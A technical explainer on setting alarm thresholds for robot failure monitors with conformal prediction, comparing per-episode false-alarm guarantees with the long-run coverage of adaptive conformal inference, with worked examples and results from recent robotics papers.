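# Per-episode false-alarm guarantees and long-run average coverage in robot failure monitoring

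## What does a robot failure monitor do, and what counts as a false alarm?

A robot failure monitor is a program that runs beside a robot's controller and raises an alarm when the current attempt at a task looks likely to fail. Most recent monitors are used with learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and joint readings into motor commands, usually after training on recorded human demonstrations. These policies do much worse on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on monitoring vision-language-action models (large policies that take a written instruction along with the images), reports success rates of 80–90% on tasks the models have seen and 30–60% on tasks they have not. Policies can also fail in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a single policy attempting the simple task of putting a square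 on a peg. It sometimes dropped the square early, dropped it late, set it down tilted or never picked it up.

A monitor reduces all this to one number per moment, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Two families of statistical methods, both called conformal prediction, offer principled ways to choose it. Both let an engineer write "5%" in a safety document, but the percentage refers to a different quantity in each.

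### One episode of 200 steps

Suppose a robot arm has 200 steps, or ten seconds at 20 steps a second, to put a square on a peg. Each attempt is called an episode (or "rollout") and ends at success, failure or the time limit. At every step, the policy sends the arm a command and the monitor computes a score, which is higher when failure looks more likely. An alarm goes off if the score exceeds a threshold, which the operator has set at 0.8. For the first 90 steps, the score varies between 0.1 and 0.4. At step 92 the square slips in the gripper and the score starts to climb. It passes 0.8 at step 97, and the alarm goes off. An episode's peak score is its highest score, so with a constant threshold, an episode contains an alarm exactly when its peak score exceeds the threshold.

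The numbers are invented but close to real ones. In the simulated tasks in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), an episode times out after 220 steps. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), the simulated robot runs at 20 steps a second, but the monitor computes a score only when the policy is queried, once every ten steps. That monitor would produce 20 scores in this episode rather than 200. From here on, a step is a moment at which the monitor computes a score.

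Researchers build the score in different ways. *SAFE* computes it with a small network that takes the policy's internal activations as input. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measure how much two successive action plans differ where they overlap in time. Xu and colleagues got their best results from a score that measures how much the current observation differs from the successful training data. The false-alarm mathematics is the same for any score, so a monitor with a bad score can still have a valid false-alarm guarantee, but it will miss failures.

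### What the alarm sets off

How much an error matters depends on what the alarm triggers. If it only switches on a warning light, a false alarm just makes a supervisor look up, though after enough of them the supervisor may stop paying attention. In *SAFE*, the robot aborts the task or a human takes over. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, also mention switching to a safe fallback and asking a human expert to demonstrate the task.

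Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues model a stop as a reset followed by a fresh attempt. They count each reset as a loss of one unit, and they count running time as a loss too, scaled so that a typical successful episode comes to 0.1 units. One of their monitors counts how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre. It caught 88% of one policy's failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. A false alarm loses about 1.24 units, because the robot has to start over on a task it was going to finish. With failures in about 14% of episodes, the monitor breaks even when 1.01% of successful episodes contain a false alarm. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so under these assumptions total losses would have been lower with the monitor switched off. Even for an ideal detector that flagged every failure at step zero, the break-even rate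 would be only 2.0–3.3% across the two main test conditions.

These prices are assumptions, and every failure in the data was a timeout in which nothing broke. If a failure could injure someone, an operator would accept a false-alarm rate far above 1%. The extra cost also depends on the response to an alarm. It fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when the same alarms triggered a scripted recovery movement instead of a reset.

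### Grading an alarm by how the episode ends

A false alarm is an alarm in an episode that succeeds, or would have succeeded if left to run. A missed failure is a failing episode without any alarm. The episode false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes that contain at least one alarm, and the detection rate is the share of failing episodes that do. Robotics papers often report the "true negative rate", which is one minus the episode false-alarm rate. A bound on the false-alarm rate does not guarantee that the monitor detects failures, because the rate counts only successful episodes. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every failure.

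When the alarm sounds at step 97, nobody can tell yet whether it is false. Römer and colleagues define failure as not completing the task within the time limit, and the robot still has 103 steps in which it might pick the square up again. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, for example, the robot sometimes recovered and finished folding a towel after a person pulled it out of place halfway through. For the same reason, *SAFE* labels each episode as a whole and does not require anyone to identify the step at which it began to go wrong.

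If an alarm stops the robot, nobody sees whether the episode would have succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and avoid it in their tests by running the monitor on recorded episodes, where an alarm changes nothing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a simulator, which allows a better test. They saved the state of the robot and its surroundings throughout each episode, then restored those states and let them play out, 128,340 times in all. Their results also show that whether an episode "would have succeeded" can depend on chance. Of 66 failed episodes by one policy, 14 contained a moment from which continuing had an estimated success chance of at least one half. An alarm that stops the robot at such a moment is hard to classify as false or correct.

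Papers differ on which alarms count as detections. Agia and colleagues credit the monitor with a detection if it raises an alarm at any step of a failing episode, which would include an alarm at step 3 when the trouble starts at step 150. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) counts only alarms at or after the annotated onset of the failure. Under both conventions, a single score above the threshold at any time in a successful episode is a false alarm. The definition of success is less settled. Xu and colleagues saw robots under altered conditions finish the task slowly and with jitter, and suggest that such episodes should perhaps count as failures. Relabeling them can lower the false-alarm rate without any change to the monitor.

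### Counting steps and counting episodes

Suppose the monitor records its scores for ten episodes of 200 steps each and stops nothing.

| Episode | Outcome | Steps above the threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 | correct |
| 2 | success | 4 | false alarm |
| 3 | success | 0 | correct |
| 4 | success | 9 | false alarm |
| 5 | success | 0 | correct |
| 6 | success | 1 | false alarm |
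| 7 | success | 0 | correct |
| 8 | success | 2 | false alarm |
| 9 | failure | 60 | detected |
| 10 | failure | 0 | missed failure |

The step alarm rate is the share of individual steps at which the score exceeds the threshold. Over the eight successful episodes it is 16 in 1,600, or 1%, while the episode false-alarm rate is 4 in 8, or 50%. With the same 1% step rate, the episode rate would be 12.5% if all 16 steps fell in episode 4, and 100% if two fell in each successful episode.

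Römer and colleagues found this gap in experiments that compared three ways of setting thresholds, aiming for 90–99% of successful episodes to pass without an alarm. When they set a separate threshold for each step, so that few successful episodes exceeded it at that step, only 65% of successful test episodes had no alarms. The two methods that set thresholds on whole episodes did better, at 84% and 87%, but still missed the target. The shortfall could be because the tests included changed objects and layouts, or because the team reused its training episodes for calibration.

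### The rank of one new number

Conformal methods use a fact about ranks to set a threshold from data. Suppose an engineer collects 19 successful episodes and records one number from each, such as the score at step 100. If nothing sets a twentieth successful episode apart from the rest, its number has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, because each of the twenty episodes is equally likely to have the largest number. The same is true of every other rank.

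The technical name for "nothing sets it apart" is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random quantities as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. This is a weaker assumption than the usual one of independent draws from one distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent.

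Now take n calibration numbers, one new number and no ties. The new number is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. For a tolerated error α, set the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration number, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The new number exceeds the threshold exactly when its rank is above k. That leaves n + 1 − k of the n + 1 equally likely places, so

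P(new number > threshold) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Ties can only lower this chance. This method is called split conformal prediction because the engineer splits the calibration data from the data used to train the score.

With n = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the largest calibration number and the chance of error is exactly 1 in 20. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* uses these values, with each episode's peak score as the number. The "+ 1" in the formula matters when episodes are this scarce. With 20 calibration numbers, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th smallest, which a new number exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule uses the 20th, which lowers the probability to 4.8%. Below a certain n, the formula gives no usable threshold. For example, with α = 0.1 and five episodes, k is 6, but there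 is no sixth number. Jadhav and colleagues had five calibration runs per stream on real robots, so they report no false-alarm rate from them.

This probability is averaged over random draws of both the calibration episodes and the new episode, so an unlucky batch of 19 calibration episodes can still yield a threshold with a higher error rate.

Exchangeability also fits episodes much better than it fits steps. The score at step 101 resembles the score at step 100 more than the score at step 5, so shuffling an episode's steps would change the pattern of scores. Episodes that each start from a fresh reset may be exchangeable, as long as conditions don't change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that break exchangeability in deployment: a changed environment, different operator behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

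A threshold set using scores from step 100 limits errors only at that step. Limiting errors across all 200 steps requires either a threshold set using a summary of the whole episode, such as the peak score, or a functional conformal band, which is a threshold that varies along the episode.

### The two guarantees

The per-episode guarantee, which both Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues prove for their monitors, concerns one new episode: if it succeeds, the chance that it contains any alarm at all is at most α. With sₜ for the score at step t and τ for the threshold,

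P(sₜ > τ at some step t of the episode | the episode succeeds) ≤ α.

Long-run average coverage, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, prove for a rule that adjusts the threshold after every outcome, concerns a stream of predictions: the share of errors among the first T of them approaches α as T grows. In symbols, with the sum running from t = 1 to T,

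(1/T) Σ errₜ → α as T → ∞.

Here errₜ is 1 if the true value falls outside the predicted set (miscoverage) and 0 otherwise. For a monitor, miscoverage means the score exceeds the threshold.

The per-episode guarantee requires a new successful episode to be exchangeable with the calibration successes. Long-run average coverage requires no assumption about the data, so it still holds when grippers wear or lighting changes, but it gives no probability of an error at any particular t. An engineer can let t count either steps or whole episodes, and the choice matters: for the eight successes in the table, the false-alarm rate was 1% of steps but 50% of episodes.

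## How can a threshold limit the chance of any false alarm in an episode?

To limit false alarms over a whole episode, an engineer can treat each successful episode as a single data point. The engineer summarizes each episode with one number that exceeds a cutoff exactly when the episode contains an alarm, then applies the rank argument to that number. Using the episode's peak score gives a constant threshold, while a functional conformal band uses a related number.

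### The peak-score threshold

Suppose the engineer runs the peg task with the alarm disconnected until the robot has succeeded 19 times. The peak scores of the 19 successes, in order of size, are

0.38, 0.41, 0.42, 0.44, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.68, 0.72, 0.79.

With 19 successful episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is again the largest peak, here 0.79. If the next successful episode is exchangeable with these, it has a 1 in 20 chance of peaking above the threshold and so containing at least one false alarm.

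In general, the threshold τ is the k-th smallest of the n calibration peaks, with k as defined earlier. For a new success with peak score M,

P(sₜ > τ at some step t) = P(M > τ) ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Römer and colleagues prove this result for their monitor, FIPER. Without ties, rounding k up brings the rate below α by less than 1/(n + 1), so the threshold isn't needlessly high. With 100 successes, for example, the threshold is the 96th smallest peak and the rate is 5/101, or 4.95%.

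The monitor compares each score with τ as it arrives and raises the alarm at the first score above τ, so it doesn't need to know the episode's maximum score in advance. Only calibration uses the maximum, and calibration episodes are already complete.

The argument also makes no assumption about how the scores within an episode relate to each other. They can drift, jump, or stay almost identical from one step to the next, because the proof depends only on ranking whole episodes rather than individual steps. Episodes can also differ in length. A long episode has more chances to produce a high score, but the calibration peaks already reflect this if new successes vary in length as the calibration successes did.

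### A threshold that follows the usual course of the task

Scores often rise and fall during a successful episode. Suppose that in the peg task the score usually stays near 0.20 while the arm reaches for the square and climbs to around 0.55 during insertion. The constant threshold of 0.79 then depends on scores from the insertion phase. If the robot drops the square at step 40 and the score jumps to 0.45, the monitor raises no alarm, even though no successful calibration episode scored that high so early.

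The functional conformal band deals with this by comparing each score with the scores that are normal at that step. The statisticians Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini devised it for curves in general, and Xu and colleagues, Römer and colleagues and *SAFE* all use versions of it for robots. The one-sided version, which has only an upper limit, works as follows:

1. Split the calibration successes at random into two sets, A and B.
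2. Average the score curves in A at each step. This gives the mean curve μ(t).
3. Use A again to compute a modulation function m(t), which is positive and sets how wide the band is at each step relative to other steps.
4. For each curve j in B, find its largest scaled deviation above the mean: Dⱼ = maxₜ (sⱼ(t) − μ(t)) / m(t).
5. With N curves in B, let h be the k-th smallest of the Dⱼ, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉.
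6. Set the threshold at step t to τₜ = μ(t) + h · m(t).

Suppose h is 2.5. At step 40, the mean is 0.20 and m is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.325 and the score of 0.45 sets off the alarm. At step 120, during insertion, the mean is 0.55 and m is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.80.

The proof is nearly the same as for the peak score. A new curve exceeds the threshold at some step exactly when D, its largest value of (s(t) − μ(t)) / m(t), is greater than h. The mean and the modulation function come from A alone, so D is calculated the same way for the new episode as for the episodes in B. The new episode's D is therefore exchangeable with theirs, and it exceeds h with probability at most α. Without the split, the calibration curves would help determine the mean, so they would tend to lie closer to it than a new curve does, and h would be too small.

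A poor choice of μ or m makes the band less useful but doesn't invalidate it. This matters for hardware experiments, where Xu and colleagues sometimes had only four successes to estimate the mean curve from. They considered two modulation functions. One is constant, so the band is equally wide throughout. The other is adaptive and equals the largest absolute deviation from the mean at each step among the curves in A, after removing any curve whose largest deviation is above the (1 − α) quantile of such deviations in A. If A is too small to support that quantile (fewer than 19 curves at α = 0.05), no curves are removed. The adaptive function makes the band wider where the successes differ more. The team used it in all its simulated tasks but mostly used the constant one on hardware.

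The published formulas differ in how they measure deviation. Römer and colleagues restate the original construction with absolute values, which give a band with an upper and a lower limit. They then drop the lower limit because an unusually low score is no reason for an alarm. The false-alarm bound still holds, since removing a limit can only remove alarms, but the threshold may be higher than necessary. Curves in B that are extreme only because they dip below the mean can raise h, even though low scores no longer trigger alarms.

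The appendix by Xu and colleagues gives the deviation as the mean minus the score, which measures how far a curve falls below the mean. Adding a quantile of that quantity to the mean does not give a valid upper threshold. For example, scores in successful episodes might usually sit slightly below a mean of 0.3 but occasionally spike to 0.7. If the largest downward deviation were 0.1, the threshold would be 0.4 and every spike would cause a false alarm. The sign may be a misprint, since the main text describes the correct upper band. An implementation based on the appendix would need to reverse the sign.

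### Why a separate threshold for each step fails

A simpler way to get a varying threshold is to take a quantile of the calibration scores at each step. This controls the step alarm rate but not the episode false-alarm rate, because different episodes can exceed the threshold at different steps.

Suppose there are 19 successful calibration episodes of 19 steps each. Every episode has low scores except for one spike, which comes at a different step in each episode. For α = 0.1, the rule sets each step's threshold at the 18th smallest of the 19 scores at that step. Only one of those scores is a spike, so the threshold is one of the low scores. At each step only one episode exceeds the threshold, about 5% of the total, but every episode exceeds it at some step. A new successful episode with its own spike would also set off the alarm. The peak-score method instead ranks the 19 spikes by height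 and sets the threshold at the second highest.

Taking the maximum score over time lets a threshold limit the chance of any false alarm in an episode, because an episode that exceeds the threshold counts as one error, no matter how many steps exceed it or when. Other ways to cover all steps jointly include Bonferroni corrections, which divide α among the steps, and copulas, which model the dependence between them.

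Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the band and the constant threshold but not to the per-step threshold. Their headline results for FIPER use the per-step threshold, so those results come without the per-episode guarantee. The per-step threshold scored best on their main metric, which rewards early detection. It caught 91% of failures, against 72% for the band and 59% for the constant threshold. It also caught them earlier, on average 30% of the way to the time limit, compared with 47% for the band and 45% for the constant threshold. However, it raised more false alarms, as the earlier comparison of the three methods showed. Römer and colleagues conclude that the two thresholds with a guarantee are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

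### How much the choice of threshold matters for detection

Xu and colleagues compared a constant threshold with a band. Both used STAC, a score by Agia and colleagues that measures disagreement between successive action plans, added up over the episode. On the simulated peg task, where a typical success took 151 steps, the constant threshold raised its alarms at step 352 on average and the band at step 119. The band detected failures faster in all eight test conditions, but a measure of accuracy weighted by the shares of successes and failures improved in only five. In one of the other three, moving a can with the camera shifted, it dropped from 0.26 to 0.05.

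The constant threshold was so late because the score is a running total. A sum of nonnegative terms never decreases, so a successful episode has its highest score at its last step, and the threshold has to lie near the final totals of the longest or least consistent successes. A failing episode may not pass that threshold until after most successes would have ended. Römer and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests and concluded that cumulative scores detect failures mainly because failures last longer. They prefer to sum only the most recent scores. A sliding window also reduces the effect of isolated spikes. In a comparison that used per-step thresholds, monitors that used only the current step raised alarms in most successful episodes.

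A band works best when successful episodes go through the task at a similar pace. If the robot misses its first grasp and succeeds on the second, later phases are delayed, and the insertion phase, which normally has high scores, may occur when the threshold is low. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if such delays are equally common in calibration, but the delayed curves will have large deviations, which increase h and make the band less sensitive. For tasks with several distinct timings, Römer and colleagues suggest a constant threshold.

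A band exists only at steps for which set A contains scores, so an episode that outlasts every episode in A eventually has no threshold. The engineer can fill the gap with padding, for instance by repeating the last score of each finished episode. This preserves the guarantee if the engineer pads all episodes by the same rule, because the padded steps of a new success can't produce a real alarm. A constant threshold needs no padding. With either kind of threshold, varying episode lengths can also let a monitor score well in tests just by measuring time. *SAFE* points out that in one common simulator failures always run to the time limit while successes stop early, so a score that only counts steps would separate them perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest when comparing scores.

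### What happens with few calibration episodes

The corrected rule gives a threshold only if k is no larger than n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The minimum is therefore 9 successful episodes for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. For a band, only the episodes in set B count toward this minimum.

Some papers leave out the "+ 1". Xu and colleagues define the band width h as the plain (1 − α) quantile of the deviations, and *SAFE* refers to their appendix for its construction. Römer and colleagues use the corrected quantile in their theorem on peak scores but the plain one in their theorem on bands. The table below applies both rules to some of the calibration sets that Xu and colleagues list, with their α of 0.05. The plain quantile here is the smallest value with at least 95% of the deviations at or below it. The table assumes exchangeability, no ties and the correct sign.

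| Successes in set B | Where | False-alarm rate, corrected rule | False-alarm rate, plain quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | hardware | no threshold | 7.7% |
| 14 | hardware | no threshold | 6.7% |
| 18 | hardware | no threshold | 5.3% |
| 23 | hardware | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 82 | simulation | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| 629 | simulation | 4.9% | 5.1% |

In five of the eight hardware setups, set B contained fewer than 19 successes, so no finite threshold can support a 5% guarantee. The best available threshold is the largest deviation, which a new success exceeds with probability 1/(N + 1). Among the hardware rows, the plain rule does worst with 23 successes, the largest of those sets, because it uses the second-largest deviation when a 5% guarantee still requires the largest. Software that interpolates between neighboring values would often set the threshold even lower.

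Xu and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied α from 0.01 to 0.1. In simulation, a higher α led to more detections and more false alarms. On hardware, changing α had little effect because there were so few episodes that several values of α selected the same calibration deviation.

The same arithmetic affects the results of Römer and colleagues, who averaged over ten target levels from 90% to 99%. In their two real-robot tasks they had ten calibration successes. For a peak-score threshold, that is enough for the 90% level but not for the other nine, because even a threshold set at the highest of ten peaks leaves a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9.1%. In simulation they had 50 successes, enough for such a threshold at every level except 99%.

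Calibrating on reused data can also make a threshold too low. FIPER trains a network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on successful episodes, then uses its error on new observations as the observation score. Römer and colleagues trained this network on the same episodes they used for calibration. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data, so the calibration scores are probably lower than those of new successful episodes. They acknowledge that the proof requires separate training and calibration sets, but say that reuse worked well in practice. *SAFE* has a milder form of the problem because it calibrates on the validation episodes it also uses to choose between versions of the detector.

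### An unlucky calibration set

The 5% is an average over calibration sets, and individual sets can miss it by a lot. Once the engineer has fixed the threshold at the highest of 19 peaks, the monitor has some definite false-alarm rate R. If the peaks are independent draws from a continuous distribution, R exceeds a value r exactly when all 19 calibration peaks fall in the lowest 1 − r of that distribution. Therefore

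P(R > r) = (1 − r)¹⁹.

The monitor's true false-alarm rate exceeds the 5% target for 38% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 10%, twice the target, for 13.5% of them, or about one in seven. The average is still 5% because other sets happen to contain an unusually high peak and lead to very few false alarms.

More data narrows the spread of R. In general, R follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. With 99 successes, the chance that R exceeds 10% falls to 2.5%. With 629 successes, the size of one of the simulated calibration sets above, R will usually lie between 3% and 7%.

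This matters because the engineer normally calibrates once and then uses the threshold for many episodes. If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps producing too many false alarms until someone recalibrates, and so does every other robot that uses the same threshold under the same conditions.

An engineer who wants more certainty can collect more successes and still use the highest peak as the threshold. Before the data are collected, the chance that R will exceed 5% with 45 successes is 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. The average false-alarm rate is then only 1/46, or 2.2%, but the threshold is higher, so the monitor misses more failures.

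### Tests on robots

Xu and colleagues' monitor, FAIL-Detect, uses no examples of failure to train the score or set the threshold. For their best score, they train a network to transform observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance between the network's output and the center of that distribution, which tends to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations. They compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and two hardware tasks, in which two robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Each simulated test condition had up to 2,000 episodes, and each hardware condition had up to 50.

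They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm. With the best score in each condition, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best of several scores was chosen after seeing the results. A false-alarm guarantee also doesn't ensure a high detection rate. If exactly 95% of successes had passed without an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a detection rate of only 57%.

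The hardware tests are too small to confirm a 5% false-alarm rate. When the team calibrated separately for each changed condition, each test set had 20 episodes, of which 9 to 18 were successes. With 12 successes, a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 54% chance of raising no false alarms, and a monitor with a true rate of 20% has a 7% chance.

FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores exceed their thresholds at the same step. One score measures how unfamiliar the observations are. The other measures how much the policy's possible next actions disagree, estimated by sampling many action plans at once. Every alarm requires the first score to exceed its threshold, so if that threshold alone limits the chance of a false alarm in an episode to α, the combined monitor has the same limit. If either score could trigger an alarm and each had a limit of α, the bound would be their sum,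 2α.

Römer and colleagues also tested the either-score version. With bands, it raised false alarms in 82% of successful episodes. The targets averaged 5.5% false alarms per score, so the combined rate should have been at most 11%. At least one of the two bands therefore missed its target by a wide margin, which the rule requiring both scores partly concealed. Besides the reuse of training episodes, the likely cause is the changed objects and layouts in 1,090 of the 1,540 test episodes. Römer and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the original conditions.

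### When conditions change after calibration

A fixed threshold can fail badly under a distribution shift. Suppose new lighting adds 0.2 to every score in the peg task without changing the robot's behavior. The threshold is still 0.79, so every success that would have peaked above 0.59 now contains an alarm. Six of the 19 calibration successes peaked above 0.59, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 32%. If the lighting adds 0.3, the estimate is 63%.

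After any change in conditions, the chance of an alarm in a successful episode is at most α + d, where d is the total variation distance between the peak-score distributions of successful episodes before and after the change. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. But the engineer rarely knows d, and estimating it requires successful episodes from the new conditions, which could equally be used to recalibrate the threshold.

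Xu and colleagues tested bands set under the original conditions after making several changes. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 centimeters partway through an episode, and the bands still worked well. On hardware, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white or gray cleaning towel with a green one. The bands then performed worse with most scores, and in some cases they flagged nearly all successes. Xu and colleagues suspect that the robot moved more clumsily under these conditions, which raised the scores even when it finished the task.

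To fix this, they calibrated a new band on successes from the changed conditions, which restores the guarantee for those conditions if there are enough episodes. For one of the two policies on the green towel, they used 20 successes. That policy succeeded in about half its attempts, so collecting 20 successes takes around 40 attempts. The operator also has to know that conditions have changed and have time to recalibrate before relying on the monitor again.

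A monitor for a general-purpose policy faces a distribution shift whenever someone gives the robot a new task. *SAFE* trains its score on successes and failures from several tasks, calibrates the band on other successes from those tasks, and tests it on tasks used for neither. On two of five benchmarks, the share of unseen-task successes without an alarm stayed close to the target 1 − α as α varied, but on the other three it was lower. None of the competing scores matched the target consistently across benchmarks either. *SAFE* attributes these mismatches to differences between the score distributions of the calibration and test tasks.

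Pooling tasks for calibration weakens the guarantee even for familiar tasks, because the guarantee then applies to a successful episode drawn from the whole mixture. One of the benchmarks used seven tasks for calibration. If each contributes the same number of successful episodes, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could mean a 35% rate on one task and zero on the other six. Guaranteeing a 5% rate for each task requires calibrating each one separately, with at least 19 successful episodes per task.

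Another approach is to anticipate the changes. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds episodes with deliberate alterations, such as extra objects on the table or reworded instructions, to the data for training and calibrating a detector of the *SAFE* type. It then tests the detector under new conditions. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The first column shows the score for predicting failure in every episode.

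| Policy and setting | Always predict failure | Original data only | Altered episodes in calibration | Altered episodes in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement in F1 came from retraining the score, and changing only the calibration data helped little. The other measure was the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. By that measure, changing only the calibration data did better than only retraining the score in three of the four settings. For π0 on the real robot, predicting failure every time had a higher F1 than any version of the detector, partly because most of the test episodes failed.

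Both measures combine results for values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, so they don't show whether the false-alarm rate met any particular target. There is also no proof that it should, because calibrating with altered episodes gives a guarantee only for new successes from the same mixture of original and altered conditions, which a real deployment may not match. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and that performance may still fall when the robot meets a change unlike those they included.

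These remedies all require collecting suitable episodes before the monitor is used. For future work, Xu and colleagues suggest continually adjusting α while the robot is running.

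## What does adaptive conformal inference guarantee?

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) is a rule for adjusting a threshold, and Gibbs and Candès proved that it achieves long-run average coverage. They developed it for forecasting problems such as stock market volatility, where conditions keep changing, so no calibration set stays representative for long.

### The update rule

In the original setting, a forecaster names a set of plausible values for the next outcome and then sees the outcome. A score measures how badly each candidate value fits the forecast, and the set contains every value whose score is at most the (1 − α) quantile of earlier scores. When conditions drift, that quantile may no longer give an error rate of α, but the quantile at some other level might. ACI looks for this level by trial and error. It keeps a working level αₜ, uses the (1 − αₜ) quantile as the threshold,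 and after each outcome sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a positive step size. An error lowers the working level by γ(1 − α), which raises the threshold. A non-error raises the level by γα, which lowers the threshold. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, an error lowers the level by 0.00475 and a non-error raises it by 0.00025, so it takes 19 non-errors to cancel one error.

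Later papers often skip the quantile and update the threshold q itself, with a step size η:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

If earlier scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the (1 − αₜ) quantile is 1 − αₜ and the two rules are identical. With other score distributions, the same change in αₜ can move the threshold a lot where scores are sparse and very little where they are closely packed.

For a monitor, each alarm counts as an error, so an alarm raises the threshold and a step without one lowers it. Suppose the peg-task monitor starts with a threshold of 0.79 and updates it directly with η = 0.02. One alarm raises the threshold to 0.809. Each silent step then lowers it by 0.001, so it returns to 0.79 after 19 steps.

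### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Xu and colleagues use "adaptive" in a different sense, for a threshold that varies across the steps of an episode. They call their functional band "adaptive functional CP" (CP stands for conformal prediction) and their version of STAC with such a band "STAC-adaptive". The engineer calibrates the threshold only once, before deployment, so step 120 has the same threshold in the thousandth episode as in the first.

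ACI changes the level during deployment in response to recent errors, so the threshold at step 120 can differ between episodes. This lets it adapt to changing conditions, whereas a functional band follows the normal course of a task. An engineer could combine them by letting ACI choose the band's α, but would need a new proof of any per-episode guarantee, since the original proof assumes a threshold fixed in advance.

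### Why the average approaches the target

The proof needs a convention for when the working level αₜ falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The threshold is infinite if αₜ is negative, so an error is impossible, and minus infinity if αₜ is above 1, so an error is certain.

With this convention, the level αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ if it starts between 0 and 1. Each update changes the level by less than γ, so a level of at least 0 can't fall below −γ in one step. If the level lands between −γ and 0, the threshold is infinite, no error occurs, and the next update raises the level. Similarly, a level between 1 and 1 + γ guarantees an error, so the next update lowers it.

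Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ Σ (α − errₜ),

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. Rearranged, this is

(1/T) Σ errₜ − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The gap between the average error rate and the target therefore depends only on the first and last working levels. Since the last level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, it can't differ from α₁ by more than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ, so

|(1/T) Σ errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

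The right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows, which proves long-run average coverage. The proof requires no assumption about the scores, so even an adversary who knows the rule could choose them.

### How long the average takes to settle

With α = α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the bound is (0.95 + 0.005) / (0.005T), or 191/T. It falls to one percentage point after 19,100 steps, which is about 96 episodes of 200 steps, or 16 minutes of continuous running at 20 steps a second. After a single 200-step episode, the bound is 95.5 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

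Nearly all of the 191 accounts for the possibility of too few errors, because a level of 0.05 has much more room to rise than to fall. The lowest level ACI can reach with these settings is −0.00475, so the first T steps contain at most 0.05T + 10.95 errors. The average error rate therefore can't exceed 6% after step 1,095. It could stay below 4% for much longer, because the first T steps can contain up to 190 fewer errors than 0.05T.

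The tighter limit on excess errors applies only when errors are counted from the start. After a long quiet period the level may be close to 1, and a stretch that begins then can contain up to 201 more errors than 5% of its steps.

The threshold can also become infinite quickly. Suppose the robot drops the square and every score is then higher than any in the calibration data. Eleven alarms in a row lower the level from 0.05 to −0.00225. The threshold is then infinite, and for the next nine steps the monitor can't raise an alarm, however high the score.

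### The chance of an error at the next step

Thresholds can produce the correct long-run average and still be useless. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a forecaster who "cheats" by predicting the set of all possible values most of the time and the empty set the rest of the time. The equivalent monitor would use an infinite threshold for 19 steps, then a threshold below every possible score for one step, and repeat. Its error rate would be exactly 5%, but its alarms would carry no information about the robot.

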